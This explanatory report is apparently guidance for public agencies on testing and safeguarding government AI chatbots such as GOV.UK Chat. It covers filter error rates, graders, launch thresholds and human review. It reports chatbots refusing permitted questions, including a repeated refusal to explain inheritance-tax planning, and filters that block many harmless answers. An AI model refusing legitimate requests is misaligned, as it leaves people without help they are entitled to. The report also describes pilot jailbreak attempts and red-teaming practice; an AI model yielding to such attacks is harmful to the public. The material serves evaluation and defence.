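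Hobbs and Hinson's system, which combines three models from different suppliers, scored 79.5% on a test where random guessing would score 50%. That is level with the best published result. The system kept 81.9% of the supported claims and caught 77.2% of the unsupported ones. One of the three models on its own kept 89.1% but caught only 66.6%. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but they froze it before the test and released its predictions, so others can check the score. Progress looks slow, since *HalluGuard* had listed a general open model, Qwen3-32B, at 77.6% a year earlier. The test documents are in English, so an agency can't assume these rates hold in other languages.

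RAGTruth is the set closest to a government chatbot's work because models wrote its claims from supplied documents. The system did better there, keeping 84.9% of supported claims and catching 90.8% of unsupported ones. But only 1,269 of the 16,371 claims were unsupported, so the system flagged about 1,150 claims correctly and 2,280 wrongly. About two-thirds of its flags were false alarms. If the system kept 84.9% of supported sentences and its errors were independent, an answer with five supported sentences would get through without a flag only 44% of the time.

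An agency therefore can't reject every answer with a flagged sentence. It could have the model rewrite the sentence closer to the official wording, then check the new version and withhold it if it still fails. For a high-stakes question, it could quote the official page instead.

Checking sentence by sentence seems to help most with long texts that are nearly all correct. On summaries of full-length news articles, Hobbs and Hinson's system caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while one of its models, judging each summary as a whole, caught 21. Typical errors were a wrong quantity or two sides swapped. A simple rule that compared numbers did less well. Across the full test, it caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones. The rule may work better for official thresholds, which a chatbot should copy exactly, but an agency should test it first.

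### Holding back claims about named people

A false claim can closely resemble its source material. Hobbs and Hinson describe one of their own AI-drafted messages, which went out unchecked and wrongly credited a lawyer with litigating an appeal decision he had only written about. The lawyer and the decision were both real. A similar mistake about a conviction could ruin someone, so claims about named people need a stricter test than other claims.

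The software first finds every person the draft mentions, including anyone the user named whom the draft calls only "she" or "the manager". For each factual claim about a person, it looks for a source passage that makes the same claim about the same individual. Two nursery managers may share a name, so the passage should also match the person's workplace or office. If no passage matches, the chatbot leaves the claim out. An agency could also bar the chatbot from repeating any accusation of crime or misconduct, even one with a source. Users who need an inspection report could still follow a link to it.

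Few answers about benefits or visas need to name a person, so this rule against names has few drawbacks. It will cause some false alarms, for instance over a minister's name or Martyn's Law, a British statute on security at public venues. A list of exceptions for current office-holders and named laws would prevent most of these. It is harder to catch an answer that identifies someone without naming them, such as the only nursery manager in a village. DSIT says GOV.UK Chat's answer check is "very likely" to catch personal data, but gives no measured rate.

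### When the chatbot can't give a full answer

GDS reports that GOV.UK Chat now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. For the other 12%, whether users get any help depends on the fallback.

A clarifying question works best when one missing fact, such as the child's age, would change the answer. The chatbot should ask for everything it needs at once, because asking requires another exchange. When the guidance covers only part of a question, the chatbot can give a partial answer if it states what is missing. Saying "I found the minimum earnings but not the other conditions" is much safer than giving the minimum alone.

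When the chatbot can't answer a question, it can still suggest where to find the answer. *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, from Government Digital Service (GDS), gives the example of a user who wants the latest accounts of a local scout group. The chatbot replies that it can't answer directly and suggests where to look. It should also explain why it has refused a question. In 2024 GDS considered telling users which rule an answer had broken, but began with one general message because that was quicker to build. However, a user whose harmless question is refused can't rephrase it sensibly without knowing what went wrong.

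Some questions need a person to answer them. Singapore's government says this is true of complicated or personal questions, and GDS plans to let users move to a department's support staff within the same chat. An agency that offers this needs enough staff to answer those users.

GOV.UK Chat also adds links so that users can check its answers, but this is a weak safeguard. The Government Digital Service (GDS) found in *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that some users thought an answer from GOV.UK couldn't be wrong, while others thought they would spot any mistake. After GDS redesigned the warnings, just under 80% of research participants understood that answers could be inaccurate, which left the rest with little reason to follow the links.

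### The arithmetic of rare harm

When harmful answers are rare, most of the answers blocked by even a very accurate filter are harmless. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It stops 950 harmful answers and misses 50, but it also blocks 9,990 harmless ones, so under 9% of its 10,940 blocks are correct.

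Most such filters score each answer and block those that score above a threshold the operator chooses. A lower threshold blocks more harmful answers, but also more harmless ones. The table shows the setting above and two others, with invented rates for all three.

| Setting | Harmful answers stopped | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers blocked | Correct share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
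| Lenient: catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| Middle: catches 95%, wrongly blocks 1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Strict: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 5% | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting blocks about 60 more harmless answers for each extra harmful one it stops. Moving from middle to strict blocks 999 more for each. The right setting depends on the harm scores that staff gave to each type of question. Suppose a wrongly blocked answer scores one point, the same as a wasted trip. The middle setting is then worthwhile for a visa deadline, at 500 points, but not quite for childcare eligibility, at 50. Only the danger to life, at 100,000, justifies the strict setting. *HaloGuard 1.0* sets a separate threshold for each category. If blocked users tend to give up on a benefit they could have had, a wrongly blocked answer should score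 higher and the thresholds should be more lenient.

The result is similar with the classifier's measured error rates. Among 1,000,000 questions, 1,000 of them harmful, it would catch 905 of the harmful ones and wrongly flag about 43,000 harmless ones. Real traffic should produce fewer false alarms, because the test collections contain harmless questions that look dangerous, while most people ask about things like opening hours.

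### Why a second filter may add little

The agency could add a second filter with the same 95% and 1% rates. If the two filters' mistakes were unrelated, the second would miss only two or three of the 50 harmful answers that got past the first. If both filters fail on the same cases, all 50 still get through. The second filter may also block different harmless answers, which would raise the number of wrong blocks to as many as 19,980.

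Layers are likely to fail together when they have a lot in common. According to DSIT's record, GOV.UK Chat uses Anthropic's Claude models to route questions, write answers and check them. A model that misinterprets a rule when writing an answer may repeat the mistake when checking it. Layers can also share a faulty source. A groundedness check would have approved America.gov's hepatitis B answers because the suspended fact sheets supported them.

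A second layer adds more if it uses different information, such as a list of current thresholds kept by policy staff, or runs on a model from another supplier. Hobbs and Hinson found that when two models from different suppliers both confidently judged a claim supported, the verdict was right 98.7% of the time, but this settled only a fifth of the claims. Testers can measure what a second layer adds by giving it only the cases that the first one missed. If the first layer missed 50 cases and the second catches 10 of them, it removes 20% of the remaining harm, however well it does on a general test.

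### Refusals and delay

Most of the 9,990 wrong blocks would affect people whose questions resemble harmful ones, such as victims of crime or patients asking about strong painkillers. If 10,000 of the million answers concerned domestic abuse and the filter wrongly blocked 30% of them, those users would receive 3,000 of the wrong blocks while the overall rate stayed at 1%. Topic filters can also block plain facts, as when America.gov stopped answering some of the political questions The Straits Times described.

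In its 2024 decision, GDS singled out false positives to monitor and accepted that some bad answers would get through, because the pilot was closed. A national service can't accept misses so easily. It should measure false positives and misses for each type of question and publish both figures together, because the public can learn very little from a filter's catch rate without knowing how many harmless questions it refuses.

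Checks also take time. GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer in its pilots, and satisfaction rose when GDS simulated faster replies. The system can check a question while it searches for pages, and discard the results if the question fails, but it has to generate an answer before checking it. In 2024 GDS combined all its rules into one request to a model instead of sending a request for each. This was faster and cheaper and did well in tests, but GDS recognised that a complex prompt might fail and would make the reasons harder to see. The current version returns the number of each broken rule, so staff at least know where to look.

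GDS found that users also liked seeing the start of an answer before the model had finished it, but this would require a substantial redesign of the guardrails. Suppose a model takes six seconds to write six sentences and the check takes two more. If the chatbot waits for the check, the user sees nothing for eight seconds. Showing the text as it is written lets the user start reading after one second, but the chatbot may have to withdraw an answer the user has already read and believed.

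The software could instead check each sentence as soon as the model finishes it. If each check takes half a second, the first sentence would appear after a second and a half. But "You can get 30 hours a week" might pass before the model has written the income limit three sentences later, and the first sentence isn't enough to judge whether the whole text is one-sided. An agency could show answers about opening hours as the model writes them and hold back answers about eligibility until the whole text has passed the check.

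## Testing before launch

Testing each guardrail separately may not show whether the whole chatbot is fit to release. To determine that, an agency has to ask the finished system realistic questions, have specialists judge the answers, and decide beforehand which results would stop the launch.

### Questions and reference answers

The best test questions come from the people who will use the service, through call-centre records, website searches and logs of earlier trials. A test made up of simple, clearly worded questions will probably overstate how well the chatbot works. The British government's launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, gives simple examples such as "How do I get maternity pay?" For *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which campaigns for taxpayers who can't afford an adviser, asked GOV.UK Chat a harder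 question, in which a person with a £33,000 pension wants to know whether to pay back "my heating payment". The question doesn't use the benefit's official name (the winter fuel payment) and gives only one of the facts that matter.

Specialists then write a reference answer for each question. In GOV.UK Chat's 2024 trial, tax authority specialists scored the answers and content designers wrote examples for comparison, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*. A useful reference answer lists the facts that must appear, the statements that must not, and the official page with the date someone checked it. It also has to cover how the chatbot should behave. For example, the launch announcement suggests asking "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?", but the chatbot is not supposed to judge whether someone qualifies. The specialists might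 accept a list of the conditions with a link to the benefits calculator.

A second specialist should answer a sample of the questions independently. If the two specialists disagree, the guidance may be unclear, and the agency should fix it before attributing errors to the chatbot.

Developers who test a chatbot on the same questions every day gradually fit it to those questions. GDS tests each change against sets of questions and does not allow fixes aimed at particular queries. An agency can check whether such a rule has worked by keeping a second set that the developers never see and using it only for the launch decision. GDS does not publish its test sets, which stops AI companies from training models on them but also prevents outsiders from judging how hard the questions are.

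### Scoring accuracy, completeness and groundedness separately

A chatbot's reply can meet one of the three standards of accuracy, completeness and groundedness but fail another, as these four real replies show. The first and last come from a test by the consumer organisation Which?, the second comes from LITRG, and the third is America.gov's answer about hepatitis B. The groundedness column is partly guesswork because only the operator can see which passages the chatbot retrieved.

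| Reply | Accurate | Complete | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the first £1,000 of rent is tax-free, but not that a landlord must choose between this allowance and actual expenses | Yes | No | Probably |
| States that giving a house to a sister creates no capital gains tax | No | No | Doubtful |
| Repeats a vaccination fact sheet that a court has suspended | No | No | Yes |
| Refuses to explain how to reduce inheritance tax | Nothing to mark | No | Nothing to mark |

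The type of failure suggests what to fix. An accurate but incomplete answer often means that the search missed a passage. A claim that the sources don't support suggests a fault in the instructions or the answer check. If a false claim is supported by a source page, somebody usually has to correct the page or its label.

GDS scores these three qualities along with reliability, safety, relevance and answer rate. Relevance needs its own score because a chatbot can give a true, well-sourced reply that doesn't answer the user's question. But a relevance score can't replace the other scores. Rasa's *The judge*, part of the documentation for a chatbot-building tool, warns that a wrong answer can score high on relevance just by addressing the question.

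### Repeating the questions

Two chatbots with 90% accuracy can differ in how consistently they answer. Suppose one is always right on 90 of 100 questions and always wrong on the other ten, while the other has a 90% chance of being right each time it answers any question. If testers ask every question five times, the first will answer 90 questions correctly all five times, but the second will do so for only about 59 (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The first chatbot's faults are easy to find and fix, but the second can answer a question correctly in testing and later give a claimant the wrong figure.

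An occasional error takes many attempts to find. If a chatbot gets a visa deadline wrong one time in ten, testers need to ask about it 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error. Asking every question that often is impractical, but testers can do it for the few dozen questions where a wrong answer could do the most damage.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several consumer chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The answers were often reliable, but there were a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Before launch, an agency can do most of this testing in an afternoon by repeating each question in a new conversation, though only testing over several days will show the effect of changes to pages and models. It should also vary the wording of the questions,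 and count an answer as a failure if the stated entitlement changes, but not if only the phrasing does.

Repeats don't replace new questions. Asking 100 questions ten times gives 1,000 answers but still covers only 100 situations.

### Using a model as the grader

Specialists can't grade thousands of answers after every change, so developers often use another language model to grade them. The grader receives the question, the chatbot's answer, and either the reference answer or the retrieved passages. As in the CitizenQuery test, it judges each claim separately, and software turns the judgments into a score.

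The result depends heavily on the grader's instructions. Pydantic's *Standard quality metrics*, also software documentation, includes a sample instruction to pass an answer only if the source passages support every claim. Another common method penalises only claims that the passages contradict. If the retrieved passages did not mention an income limit, a claim that none exists would fail under the first method and pass under the second. A public body should use the first method.

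A cheaper method converts two texts into numbers and compares them to measure how similar their meanings are. The developers of a chatbot for people who write official impact assessments used this alongside a model grader, according to *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (2025). The method is poor at catching wrong thresholds, however, because it treats "the limit is £100,000" and "the limit is £10,000" as nearly the same.

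A grader may also share the blind spots of the model it grades. GDS's published test software, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, can use Amazon's Nova models to grade answers written by Anthropic's Claude. Using another company's model reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. Rasa's documentation also recommends keeping the grader on the same version. Otherwise a score could rise from 88% to 90% just because a new grader is more lenient.

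To check a grader, specialists mark a sample without seeing its verdicts. In this invented example, they mark 200 answers.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists accept (180) | 174 | 6 |
| Specialists reject (20) | 8 | 12 |

The grader agrees with the specialists on 186 answers, or 93%. This sounds excellent, but a grader that passed everything would score 90%, and this one misses eight of the 20 bad answers. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

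kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 82.8% because both sides pass most answers, so kappa is about 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The agency should compare this with the kappa between two specialists, since no grader can be expected to agree with specialists more than they agree with each other.

The most important measure is the share of bad answers that the grader misses. With only 20 bad answers, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. Testers can create more bad answers by planting errors, such as a changed threshold or a deleted condition, and should report the miss rate separately for errors that would do serious harm. GDS uses both model graders and structured marking by people, but its official record doesn't include a figure for how well the two agree.

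### GOV.UK Chat's pilots

After three internal phases in 2023, the Government Digital Service (GDS) tried its chatbot with a dozen users and then invited 1,000 (GDS, *The findings of our first generative AI experiment*, 2024). The answers were not accurate enough to meet GOV.UK's standards, according to GDS's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), which introduced a larger trial on selected business pages. DSIT (2024) warned that this trial would still produce some errors and said it would provide evidence to inform any wider release.

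GDS ran two public pilots, the first on the web and the second in the GOV.UK app.

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 in four weeks |
| Answers reviewed | 1,084 question-and-answer pairs and 419 conversations | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
| Use of the service | 4,764 user journeys | All 641 users |
| Observation | 99 remote tests with five timed tasks each; 15 week-long diaries, with 30 hours of interviews and observation | 12 people from three user groups |
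| Surveys | 576, with a review of the 2,135 questions those users asked | 45 |
| Other work | Close analysis of 29 conversations | 144 people compared four answer speeds and three ways of showing a response |

GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. Specialists and automated tools assessed the answers, counting one as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. This definition is demanding, since an answer could fail for being incomplete even if it contained nothing false. But because the figure combines accuracy with completeness, the public can't tell how many of the remaining 10% were merely incomplete and how many could have caused someone to lose a benefit.

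The definition also ties accuracy to the published guidance. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, GOV.UK Chat doesn't search the detailed manuals of the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), when answering tax questions. An answer can therefore match the guidance but omit an exception that appears only in a manual.

The 14-point rise probably reflects real improvement, but its cause is unclear. The 2024 trial used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and GDS later moved to Claude and rebuilt much of the retrieval system. The users and their questions also changed. Running the old and new versions on the same questions would show how much of the rise came from the software.

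GDS also reports that the chatbot answered 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). Operators should publish this combined figure, because refusing difficult questions can raise a chatbot's accuracy. GDS says GOV.UK Chat is more accurate than popular consumer assistants on government questions, but does not publish the scores.

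### How precise the 90% is

GDS does not specify the sample behind the 90%. The likeliest is the 1,338 in-scope questions from the app pilot. If they were a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,338) = 0.016

The margin of error is 1.6 percentage points either way, so the true figure would probably be between 88.4% and 91.6%. If only 88% of those questions got an answer, the margin grows to 1.7 points. It also grows somewhat because one user's questions tend to resemble each other.

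This is precise enough for the average but not for a single topic, because a topic with 100 answers has a margin of error of nearly six points. The average can also hide a weak topic. If 30% of the questions were about tax and the chatbot got 80% of those right, it would still reach 90% overall by getting 94% of the rest right.

The margin of error accounts only for chance in sampling, not for marking mistakes or differences between the pilot's volunteers and later users. The Home Office has had this problem with a tool that summarises asylum cases for officials. Spot checks found higher error rates than the pilot had, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. GDS reduced the risk by making GOV.UK Chat available without publicity in March 2026 and watching how people used it. In May, GDS reported "the same level of performance" as in the pilot but gave no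 new accuracy figures.

### The 508 attempts and outside attackers

GDS recorded 508 attempts during the two pilots to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful reply, and reports that the guardrails stopped them all. This doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the attempts were independent and each had a 0.6% chance of getting past the guardrails, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 508 would be stopped. At a 0.6% failure rate, 10,000 attempts would produce about 60 harmful replies.

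The attempts in the pilot were not a random sample of what the chatbot will face. Most people in a pilot are probably curious rather than determined, and one of them may have sent dozens of similar messages. After a national launch, someone who finds a method that works can share it, and the next thousand attempts may all succeed. GDS can also count only the attempts that its staff or software recognised.

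Red teaming, in which people try to break the system, gives better evidence about determined attackers. Colleagues from across government began red teaming the chatbot for GDS in 2023, and GDS later brought in the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence and the AI Security Institute. According to GDS's official record, the institute's assessment and a separate security check both found the chatbot resilient, but neither could guarantee that every attack would fail. In a written parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd describes the chatbot's effectiveness as subject to "independent evaluation". The answer does not name an evaluator from outside government. The institute has expertise, but both it and GDS belong to DSIT.

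An agency should also hire testers who are independent of the department and the model's supplier. The testers need written goals drawn from the content rules, such as getting the chatbot to accuse a named person of a crime or praise a party. They should test the complete service as users will see it, then test the model in a closed environment with some guardrails off. Their report should record how much time and skill each success took, because a fault that takes an expert three days to find is less urgent than one a novice can find in five minutes. After the repairs, a different team should try again, since the first team will tend to repeat methods that the developers have already blocked. The testers should include people who know the service and its users, such as a former caseworker who may know which innocent question about benefits will produce a humiliating answer.

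### The criticism at launch

A test that marks only a chatbot's conclusions can pass an answer whose reasoning is false. An example is the answer about tax-free childcare that the tax expert Dan Neidle criticised at the May 2026 launch. Its conclusion, that a parent on exactly £100,000 would keep the benefit, fits HMRC's *Make the most of Playday with Tax-Free Childcare*, which gives the condition as earning "no more than £100,000" each. But the reason it gave, that the benefit has no upper income limit, was false.

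But the limit applies to each parent's adjusted net income, as a Treasury minister explains in Parallel Parliament's *Childcare* (2025). Adjusted net income includes other taxable income, such as savings interest, minus certain pension contributions. Neidle's invented parent would be over the limit with a few pounds of interest and no deductions. The answer would fail under a scheme that marks each claim, because the reason it gives is false. It would also fail GDS's own standard, because no correct GOV.UK page could give that reason.

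LBC reports that the minister, Ian Murray, replied that the chatbot had been "tested to essentially destruction" and compared it favourably with human staff. His department told National Technology News (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*) that it disputed Neidle's framing and that the chatbot had responded appropriately to his questions. That second claim is hard to accept for the childcare answer, which misstated the law. Good average scores do not justify defending such an error, and a plain correction would have done more for public trust.

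Researchers could test Murray's comparison by putting the same questions to the chatbot and to helpline staff, then giving the answers to markers who don't know which is which. They should also count the people who give up waiting. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, an advisory firm's commentary, makes the related point that a model can beat a person on a chosen measure while the service around it is less reliable.

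### Independent tests after launch

LITRG tested GOV.UK Chat on common tax questions in May and found it less than 90% accurate, though LITRG gave no exact figure and its sample was small. The chatbot did well on a question about £5,000 of bank interest. It gave the £10,000 threshold for registering, mentioned other reasons for filing a return and explained how tax on savings can be collected without a return.

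The answer about the house was the worst that LITRG describes. Tax law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value, so someone who gives a sister a house may owe a lot of tax. The answer about heating support began "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." That would be right if the £33,000 pension were the person's only income, but the £35,000 threshold applies to total taxable income. The chatbot added that the user should check, but someone who read only the first sentence would miss this. Reviewers should therefore score the first sentence on its own as well as the whole answer.

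Which? found that the chatbot left new digital reporting rules out of its answer about rent but explained them in detail when asked directly. It evidently had the information but did not connect it to a landlord's question. Testers who ask about the rules only by name would miss this fault. The chatbot also repeatedly refused to answer the inheritance tax question, even after the reporter rephrased it as suggested.

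These testers chose their own questions and published the interesting answers, so their results can't disprove the 90% figure. The results still suggest that GDS should publish accuracy by topic, especially since tax was among the most in-demand subjects after the quiet release. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) restated LITRG's findings in July and mentioned no correction to the answer about the house.

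### How fewer errors can do more harm

The launch decision should depend on both the number of errors and the harm they do. Suppose an agency puts the same 1,000 questions to two chatbots and scores the errors with the harm points from the earlier example, where one point is a wasted trip. All the numbers are invented.

| Error | Harm of each | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong office hours | 1 | 30 errors | 77 errors |
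| Wrong childcare eligibility | 50 | 18 errors | 20 errors |
| Wrong visa deadline | 500 | 12 errors | 3 errors |
| Total errors | | 60 | 100 |
| Total harm | | 6,930 | 2,577 |

Chatbot A is 94% accurate and chatbot B is 90%, but A does about 2.7 times as much harm. People may dispute scoring a wrong visa deadline at 500 points, but B would do less harm at any score above about 16. A made 12 of the 15 visa errors, and a difference that large is unlikely to be luck. If both chatbots were equally prone to visa errors, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

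A random sample of questions rarely includes enough from users in danger. If they send one message in a thousand, a sample of 1,338 would contain only one or two on average. The agency therefore needs a separate test set, perhaps 300 such messages written with crisis workers. Even if the chatbot handled all 300 correctly, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. When staff calculate overall accuracy, they should weight each type of question by its share of real traffic so that the added messages don't distort the average.

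### Languages, nations and devices

An average can also hide poor service to one group. GDS's account of the pilots gives accuracy "across all topics" but not by user group. Testers can ask people with limited English, older people and people with learning disabilities to request the same information in their own words, then compare the results.

Such comparisons need large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, testers need nearly 700 answers from each group. Asking matched versions of the same question usually requires fewer, because the questions are equally hard for both groups.

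GOV.UK Chat has no translation feature because the government can't yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate, Which? reports. People will still type in other languages, so testers should check how the chatbot responds. If an agency offers another language, a fluent specialist should write reference answers in it, since a translated test can miss the words people use.

Testers in the UK also need to cover all four nations. Full Fact found that several consumer chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Reference answers should require the chatbot to name the nation its answer covers or ask where the user lives.

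An accurate answer can still be hard to use on some devices. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* reports, from the app's accessibility statement, that Android users who navigate with an external keyboard can't select individual links in the chatbot's answers. The screen also doesn't scroll to the part being read when an answer is very long. GDS relies on links to let people check the answers, so these keyboard users lose a safeguard. The app pilot ran on Apple's test system, which doesn't cover Android. An agency should therefore test on every kind of device it supports, with people who use assistive technology daily.

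### A threshold agreed beforehand

In its account of the pilots, GDS says the findings gave it confidence to release the chatbot, but it doesn't give a score that would have stopped the release. Readers therefore can't tell whether 90% comfortably met the team's standard or whether the team lowered that standard after two years of work. The agency should write down its thresholds before the final test, publish them and name the official who will decide whether to launch. The thresholds below are invented examples.

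| Final test | Required result | If the chatbot fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 real questions | The lower end of the margin of error is at least 90% accuracy | Delay the launch |
| 300 questions about visa deadlines | No wrong deadline | Send these questions to staff |
| 300 messages from users in danger | The emergency number appears every time | Delay the launch |
| 200 questions asked five times each | The same entitlement every time for 98% of questions | Give general information only |
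| Matched questions from each user group | No group is more than three points below the average | Fix the fault or delay the launch |
| Two weeks of attacks by outsiders | No serious harmful reply after repairs | Repair and test again |

Requiring the lower end of the margin of error to be at least 90% guards against a lucky pass. If only the measured score had to reach 90%, a chatbot whose true accuracy was exactly 90% would pass about half the time. With 1,500 test answers, a chatbot needs a measured score of about 91.5% to pass.

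A fixed threshold can delay a chatbot that would still be better than what people use now. The agency should therefore test its website search and helpline with the same questions before it sets the threshold. If helpline staff get 4% of visa deadlines wrong, requiring the chatbot to make no errors on 300 questions may keep people on a worse service. In that case, officials can set a looser threshold, as long as they do so before they see the chatbot's score.

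The agency may discover that a threshold was badly chosen, perhaps because a reference answer was out of date. It should then publish the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change, and repeat the test with fresh questions. The agency must launch the same version that passed. If the supplier replaces the model the week before launch, the agency will have tested a different chatbot from the one it launches.

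## Human review of answers and actions

Even a chatbot that passes its launch tests will give some bad answers. Agencies often say that a person will check its work, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires them to make such checks possible for high-risk systems. How much protection this gives depends on where in the process the reviewers work, how many there are and whether they notice mistakes.

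### Where a reviewer can intervene

The table sets out five positions and what a reviewer needs in each. Real services often provide less.

| Position | What the reviewer sees | Time available | What the reviewer may overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each answer | The question, the draft and its source passages | A few minutes, while someone waits | Any draft, before it goes out |
| Taking over a flagged conversation | The whole conversation and the reason for the flag | As long as the user needs, with others in the queue | Everything from then on, including earlier answers |
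| Checking a sample afterwards | A stored conversation | Enough to look up the rules | Usually nothing for that user, but the page or rule behind the mistake |
| Using the chatbot as a caseworker's adviser | The client, the client's papers and the suggestion | The length of the appointment | Any suggestion |
| Approving an action | The completed form, the evidence and the effect of approval | Until the deadline for the claim | The whole action, before it takes effect |

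Citizens Advice, a network of British charities that gives free advice on matters such as debt and benefits, has tried having a person approve every answer. Its advisers put clients' questions to Caddy, an assistant the charity developed with the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence. According to Stanford Law School, Caddy searches only trusted sources, such as GOV.UK and the charity's own guidance, and proposes a reply with links. A supervisor then checks and edits the reply. *Introducing Caddy*, the developers' documentation, says the adviser sees nothing until this check is complete.

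UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports on early trials covering more than 1,000 calls. About 80% of the replies were good enough to pass on unchanged, usually within four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as a control group to say they felt confident in their advice. A later government page, *Frontline services*, lists Caddy as live and claims it halved response times.

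The official summary, *Caddy*, credits the human check with reducing the risk from hallucination. The 80% pass rate can't establish that, because a supervisor who approved every reply unread would pass 100%. The advisers' confidence isn't evidence of accuracy either. To find out how many errors got through, a second expert would have to re-mark a sample of the approved replies.

Staff should take over from the chatbot (escalation) when the user asks for a person, keeps rewording the same question or sets off a filter. They need the whole conversation, because the chatbot may have given a false answer that needs correcting first. They also need the user's case record, because without it they can often do little more than repeat the general guidance. GDS found that some people in its pilots wanted an adviser who could see their personal information, which GOV.UK Chat doesn't yet offer. If nobody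 is on duty, the chatbot should tell the user when someone will be.

Reviewers who check a sample of chatbot answers afterwards have time to look things up, but by then the user may have acted on the answer and left no contact details. GDS reviewed answers to about 4.5% of the questions asked in its web pilot. A caseworker who consults a chatbot can ask the client for a missing fact, but may be the only person who checks the chatbot's suggestion, and has to do so while the client waits.

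An official needs to see more than the completed form before approving a chatbot's action. Suppose a mother tells a chatbot that she earns £900 a month, and it enters £900 on her childcare application as her expected earnings for the next three months. An official who sees only the form will find her below the £2,643.68 minimum and refuse her, although she will earn £2,700. If he also sees what she typed, he can spot the mistake. The screen should therefore distinguish the applicant's own words from entries the chatbot inferred or copied from government records. The official also needs a way to return the form with a question, since approving and refusing would both be wrong in this case.

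### What review costs

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers a month and a person spends three minutes checking each one. The checks would take 50,000 hours a month, so the agency would need about 333 reviewers working 150 hours each. If the service runs day and night, an average of 69 reviewers would have to be on duty, with more at busy times. Users who now get an answer in seconds would wait minutes. A council whose chatbot gives 15,000 answers a month would need only five reviewers, so a small service may be able to afford full review.

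Three minutes may not be enough to review a longer text. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* describes two pilots in which advisers at a British debt charity checked more than 500 AI-drafted letters. Over 45% were ready to send, and another 47% needed edits that took less than two to three minutes. Up to 8% needed more work. The editing times probably don't include reading the letter and comparing it with the conversation.

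A large service will usually check a sample of answers, plus those its filters flag. A 2% sample of the million answers is 20,000, and the middle filter setting in the earlier example blocked another 10,940. At three minutes each, these checks would take about 1,550 hours, which is work for 10 staff. If half the flagged cases turned into ten-minute conversations, the agency would need about 15 staff.

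The saving comes from leaving almost 97% of the answers unread. If the chatbot makes the same mistake in 100 answers, a 2% sample will miss all of them about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). If the mistake is in only ten answers, the sample will miss it 82% of the time. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they read. If they recognise only half, they will miss the mistake in 100 answers 37% of the time.

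Reviewers are more likely to catch mistakes on dangerous subjects if they check a larger share of those answers, and this takes little extra time. Suppose 10,000 of the million answers concern visa deadlines, and 20 of those contain the same mistake. A 2% sample of all answers would include about 200 of the visa answers and have a 67% chance of missing the mistake. Checking 2,000 visa answers instead cuts that chance to about 1% and takes another 90 hours, less than a month's work for one person.

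Flagged cases are also hard to review because most may be harmless. In that example, only 950 of the 10,940 blocked answers were harmful, so reviewers would have to release more than ten harmless answers for each one they should stop. After releasing ten in a row, a reviewer may release the next from habit. If reviewers released 10% of the harmful answers, 95 would reach users, nearly twice as many as the 50 that the filter missed.

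### An experiment with caseworkers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite signs that it is wrong. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured how chatbot suggestions affect people who help Americans apply for food assistance. The participants were 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, with four years' experience on average. These caseworkers, who don't decide claims, guide clients through a dozen or more programmes, so few of them can become experts in each.

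Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food-assistance rules. The researchers based the questions on errors that agencies make, and auditors verified the answers. A randomly chosen control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 saw a suggestion beside each question, which appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had prepared the suggestions beforehand from the output of language models, which let them set the chatbot's accuracy at one of ten levels, from 53% to 100%.

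| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers in the group | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Random guessing would have scored 20% to 25%, so the questions were hard but not impossible. Even poor chatbots raised scores on average. Caseworkers with the best chatbots scored 76%, but they would have scored at least 96% if they had followed every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this gap the "AI underreliance plateau" and find that it begins at a chatbot accuracy of around 80%.

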